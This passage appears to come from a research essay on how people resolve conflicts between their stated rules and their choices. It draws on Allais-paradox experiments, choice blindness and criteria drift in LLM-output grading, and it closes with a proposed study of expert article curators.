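An older experiment used arguments instead of general rules. It concerned a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, which can be described with 100 numbered tickets.

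| Choice | Option | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Risky | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Second | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second | Risky | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, and the other 11 tickets are identical in both choices. According to the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence, people should therefore take the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Leonard Savage, who proposed the principle, first made the popular pair of choices himself, then reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

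In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. In their first experiment, 29 people made hypothetical choices, read an argument for the opposite behaviour and chose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money, and violations again persisted after people read the argument.

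In Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, participants read arguments for and against the principle before choosing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, participants rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet most of them followed the principle in the Allais problem. So an expert may approve of an argument and still not decide cases by it.

These results fit the reanalysis better than they fit the headline figure of 47%. Independence was one of the rules for which people were no more inclined to correct a violation than to follow an absurd control rule.

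### Pressure to be consistent

People have more information when they reconsider a verdict, which is a reason to trust the new one. But when a screen shows a rule beside a choice that breaks it, the curator may also think something needs fixing, and could change the choice to look consistent without preferring the new one.

In the retirement study, people left 98% of their consistent answers alone when asked to reconsider, so the request by itself isn't enough to make people change their answers. The control rules provide a better estimate of the pressure to revise, because a subject who changes a choice to fit an absurd rule probably isn't expressing a considered wish. In the Ohio laboratory, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of control violations, compared with 47% for the standard rules. As a rough guess, up to two-fifths of the revisions in favour of the standard rules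 might have happened even if the rules had no merit. The guess is rough because few people accepted the controls, and those who did may have been unusually confused or obedient.

In the online study of independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave people a cognitive reflection test, which uses problems whose obvious answer is wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of violations and gave up the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores did each about equally often. So the people who changed their choices were not, on the whole, the highest scorers. They also decided faster than those who gave up the rule, which could mean that they felt strongly or that they thought about it less.

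A developer can reduce the pressure by describing the conflict neutrally and requiring the curator to answer, with neither the rule nor the pick as the default. Even if the developer asks politely, the curator could still be uneasy about contradicting themselves.

### Failure to understand the rule

A developer learns little from whether people keep or drop a rule they don't understand. Of the people in the Ohio laboratory who accepted dominance, 85% broke it at least once, and they left about half of those conflicts unresolved. Few people would knowingly prefer a worse chance of the same money, so many of them probably didn't see how the rule applied. Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains most of their results. Their participants corrected violations of two rules about simple lotteries, but not of the three rules that involve mixing lotteries.

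The obvious remedy is to test understanding directly. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) evaluated ways of detecting choices that a better-equipped decision-maker would change. They found that evidence of a specific misunderstanding was a good sign of such a choice, but that this method missed many of them. Low confidence was a poor sign, because people often reported it when they didn't know whether a gamble would pay off or liked both options about equally.

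A developer should therefore ask the curator how the written rule applies to a few new articles, rather than rely on asking "How sure are you?" If the answers are wrong, the developer should put off adjudication.

Bernheim and colleagues also prefer the word "improvable" to "mistake", because a shortcut can be sensible for someone with limited time and still give worse results than a full analysis. Picking articles by famous authors may be a reasonable way to get through 2,000 articles in a week. The curator could defend the habit and still not want a program to copy it, since the program has time to check every article's evidence.

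### Defending a choice one never made

Adjudication usually includes asking experts for their reasons, but experiments on *choice blindness* suggest caution in treating a good reason as confirmation of a pick. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings.

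The effect extends to principles. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

This can happen to a curator without any trickery. If the curator picked A but the database recorded B by mistake, the curator may look at the record and explain why B was the better article. The developer would then add a clause to the rule for a preference that came from a recording error. This is another reason to have the curator pick again before seeing the old pick.

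It is unclear how often experts would be fooled about their own cases. A curator who has spent an hour on an article may be harder to fool than someone who has made a quick, inconsequential judgment about which of two strangers is more attractive. But an expert who has labelled thousands of cases will have forgotten most of them. Either way, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the expert made the choice for that reason, or made it at all.

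### Standards that shift during grading

Judging cases can change the curator's standard, even if the curator understands the rule and remembers the picks. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to grade the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but they also learned from grading what their criteria should be. They added criteria when they noticed new kinds of failure, and reinterpreted existing ones based on what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* and argued that people cannot fully settle some criteria before seeing the outputs.

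The study had nine participants, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is. In later work on experts, the nine reviewers of business proposals also changed many of their scores in a second round, although some of those changes were probably noise.

Drift makes a revision harder to interpret, because a curator who reviews 50 disputed articles is also grading 50 more articles. Suppose the curator drops "fame not at all" near the end. The conflict may have exposed an omission that was there from the start, or the curator may have started to prefer well-known authors during the review. In the second case, the original rule accurately described what the curator wanted at the time, so there was no description–intent mismatch.

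Having the expert judge a few of the earliest articles again at the end of the review can show whether their standard has changed. If it has, verdicts from the beginning and end shouldn't go into the same model without being rechecked.

### From lotteries to expert cases

The percentages from these experiments are not sound forecasts for experts. A full description of a lottery needs only its prizes, their probabilities and, at most, how the prizes line up with those of the alternative. An expert's case nearly always has features that nobody recorded, and these can justify an exception. The Ohio subjects could keep a rule or drop it, but they couldn't amend it. Given the chance, an expert might often say that the rule is right except for essays, or that it needs to mention an author's record. Subjects gave up the rule in 13% of violations, which is therefore probably a poor guide to how often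 experts would change theirs.

Who wrote the rule also matters. The lottery subjects accepted or declined rules written by economists. An expert who wrote the rule may defend it out of pride, or may readily amend it, knowing it was only ever an approximation. Most of the food-donation stakeholders in Pittsburgh chose the model trained on their choices over rules they had written themselves, so it isn't safe to assume that people usually favor their stated principles over their choices.

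A little evidence comes from people with relevant experience. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon published a study of business executives who made risky choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and then discussed their answers with him for about half an hour. Benjamin and colleagues report that most of the executives' choices followed the principles from the start or after the discussion. However, later researchers worried that the discussion had steered people. The principles were also, again, general ones rather than the executives' own rules for running a business.

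Three findings seem likely to carry over, because they don't depend on anything specific to lotteries. People who sincerely want to follow a rule may break it as often as people who don't. Many will leave a conflict unresolved unless someone forces them to settle it. Whether people favor the rule or the choice varies so much between rules, displays and groups that a developer has to check which they favor for each clause.

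### An experiment with experts

To test how far the lottery results apply, researchers could recruit professional article editors and members of the public. Both groups would do a short version of the lottery experiment and also pick articles for a reading list under a rule they had written themselves. If the same editors behave differently in the two tasks, the difference must come from the tasks. If editors and the public behave differently in the same task, expertise is a possible reason.

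For the article task, each person would write a rule, check that the program applied it as intended, and choose one article from each of 200 pairs. Several weeks later, they would repeat the choices that had broken the rule, without seeing the rule or their earlier answers. The researchers would keep only the violations that recurred, then assign people at random to three groups.

| Group | What people see | What it measures |
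|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | Their own rule beside a pick that breaks it | The response to a real conflict |
| Altered rule | Their rule with one clause secretly reversed, beside a pick that breaks the altered clause | Willingness to go along with a rule they never wrote |
| No conflict shown | The same pair again, without the rule or the earlier pick | Slips and shifting standards |

People in the first two groups would have to actively choose whether to change the pick, change the rule, add an exception or a missing feature, or leave the conflict unresolved. Afterwards, the researchers would tell the altered-rule group about the alteration and let them correct their answers.

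Six weeks later, everyone would pick from new pairs in which the disputed clause would decide the choice. They would also say whether they wanted a program to follow the rule or imitate their picks on similar articles. The program would then choose part of a list that they had to publish under their own names. Both measures are necessary because an editor who rejected fame as a criterion in the review but still picks famous authors may want the program to ignore fame.

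With about 47 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the real and altered rules as large as the one between the standard and control rules in the Ohio laboratory (47% against 20%), even if each person saw only one conflict. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the online replication (21% against 7%) would take about 95 people per group.

If the editors mostly changed their choices in the lottery task but added exceptions and features in the article task, lottery experiments would overstate how often an expert's choices, rather than their stated rules, are mistaken. If people changed their choices to fit an altered clause as readily as to fit their own, developers would have to stop treating a revision made while looking at the rule as evidence of intent. They would have to rely instead on new choices and on decisions made after a delay.
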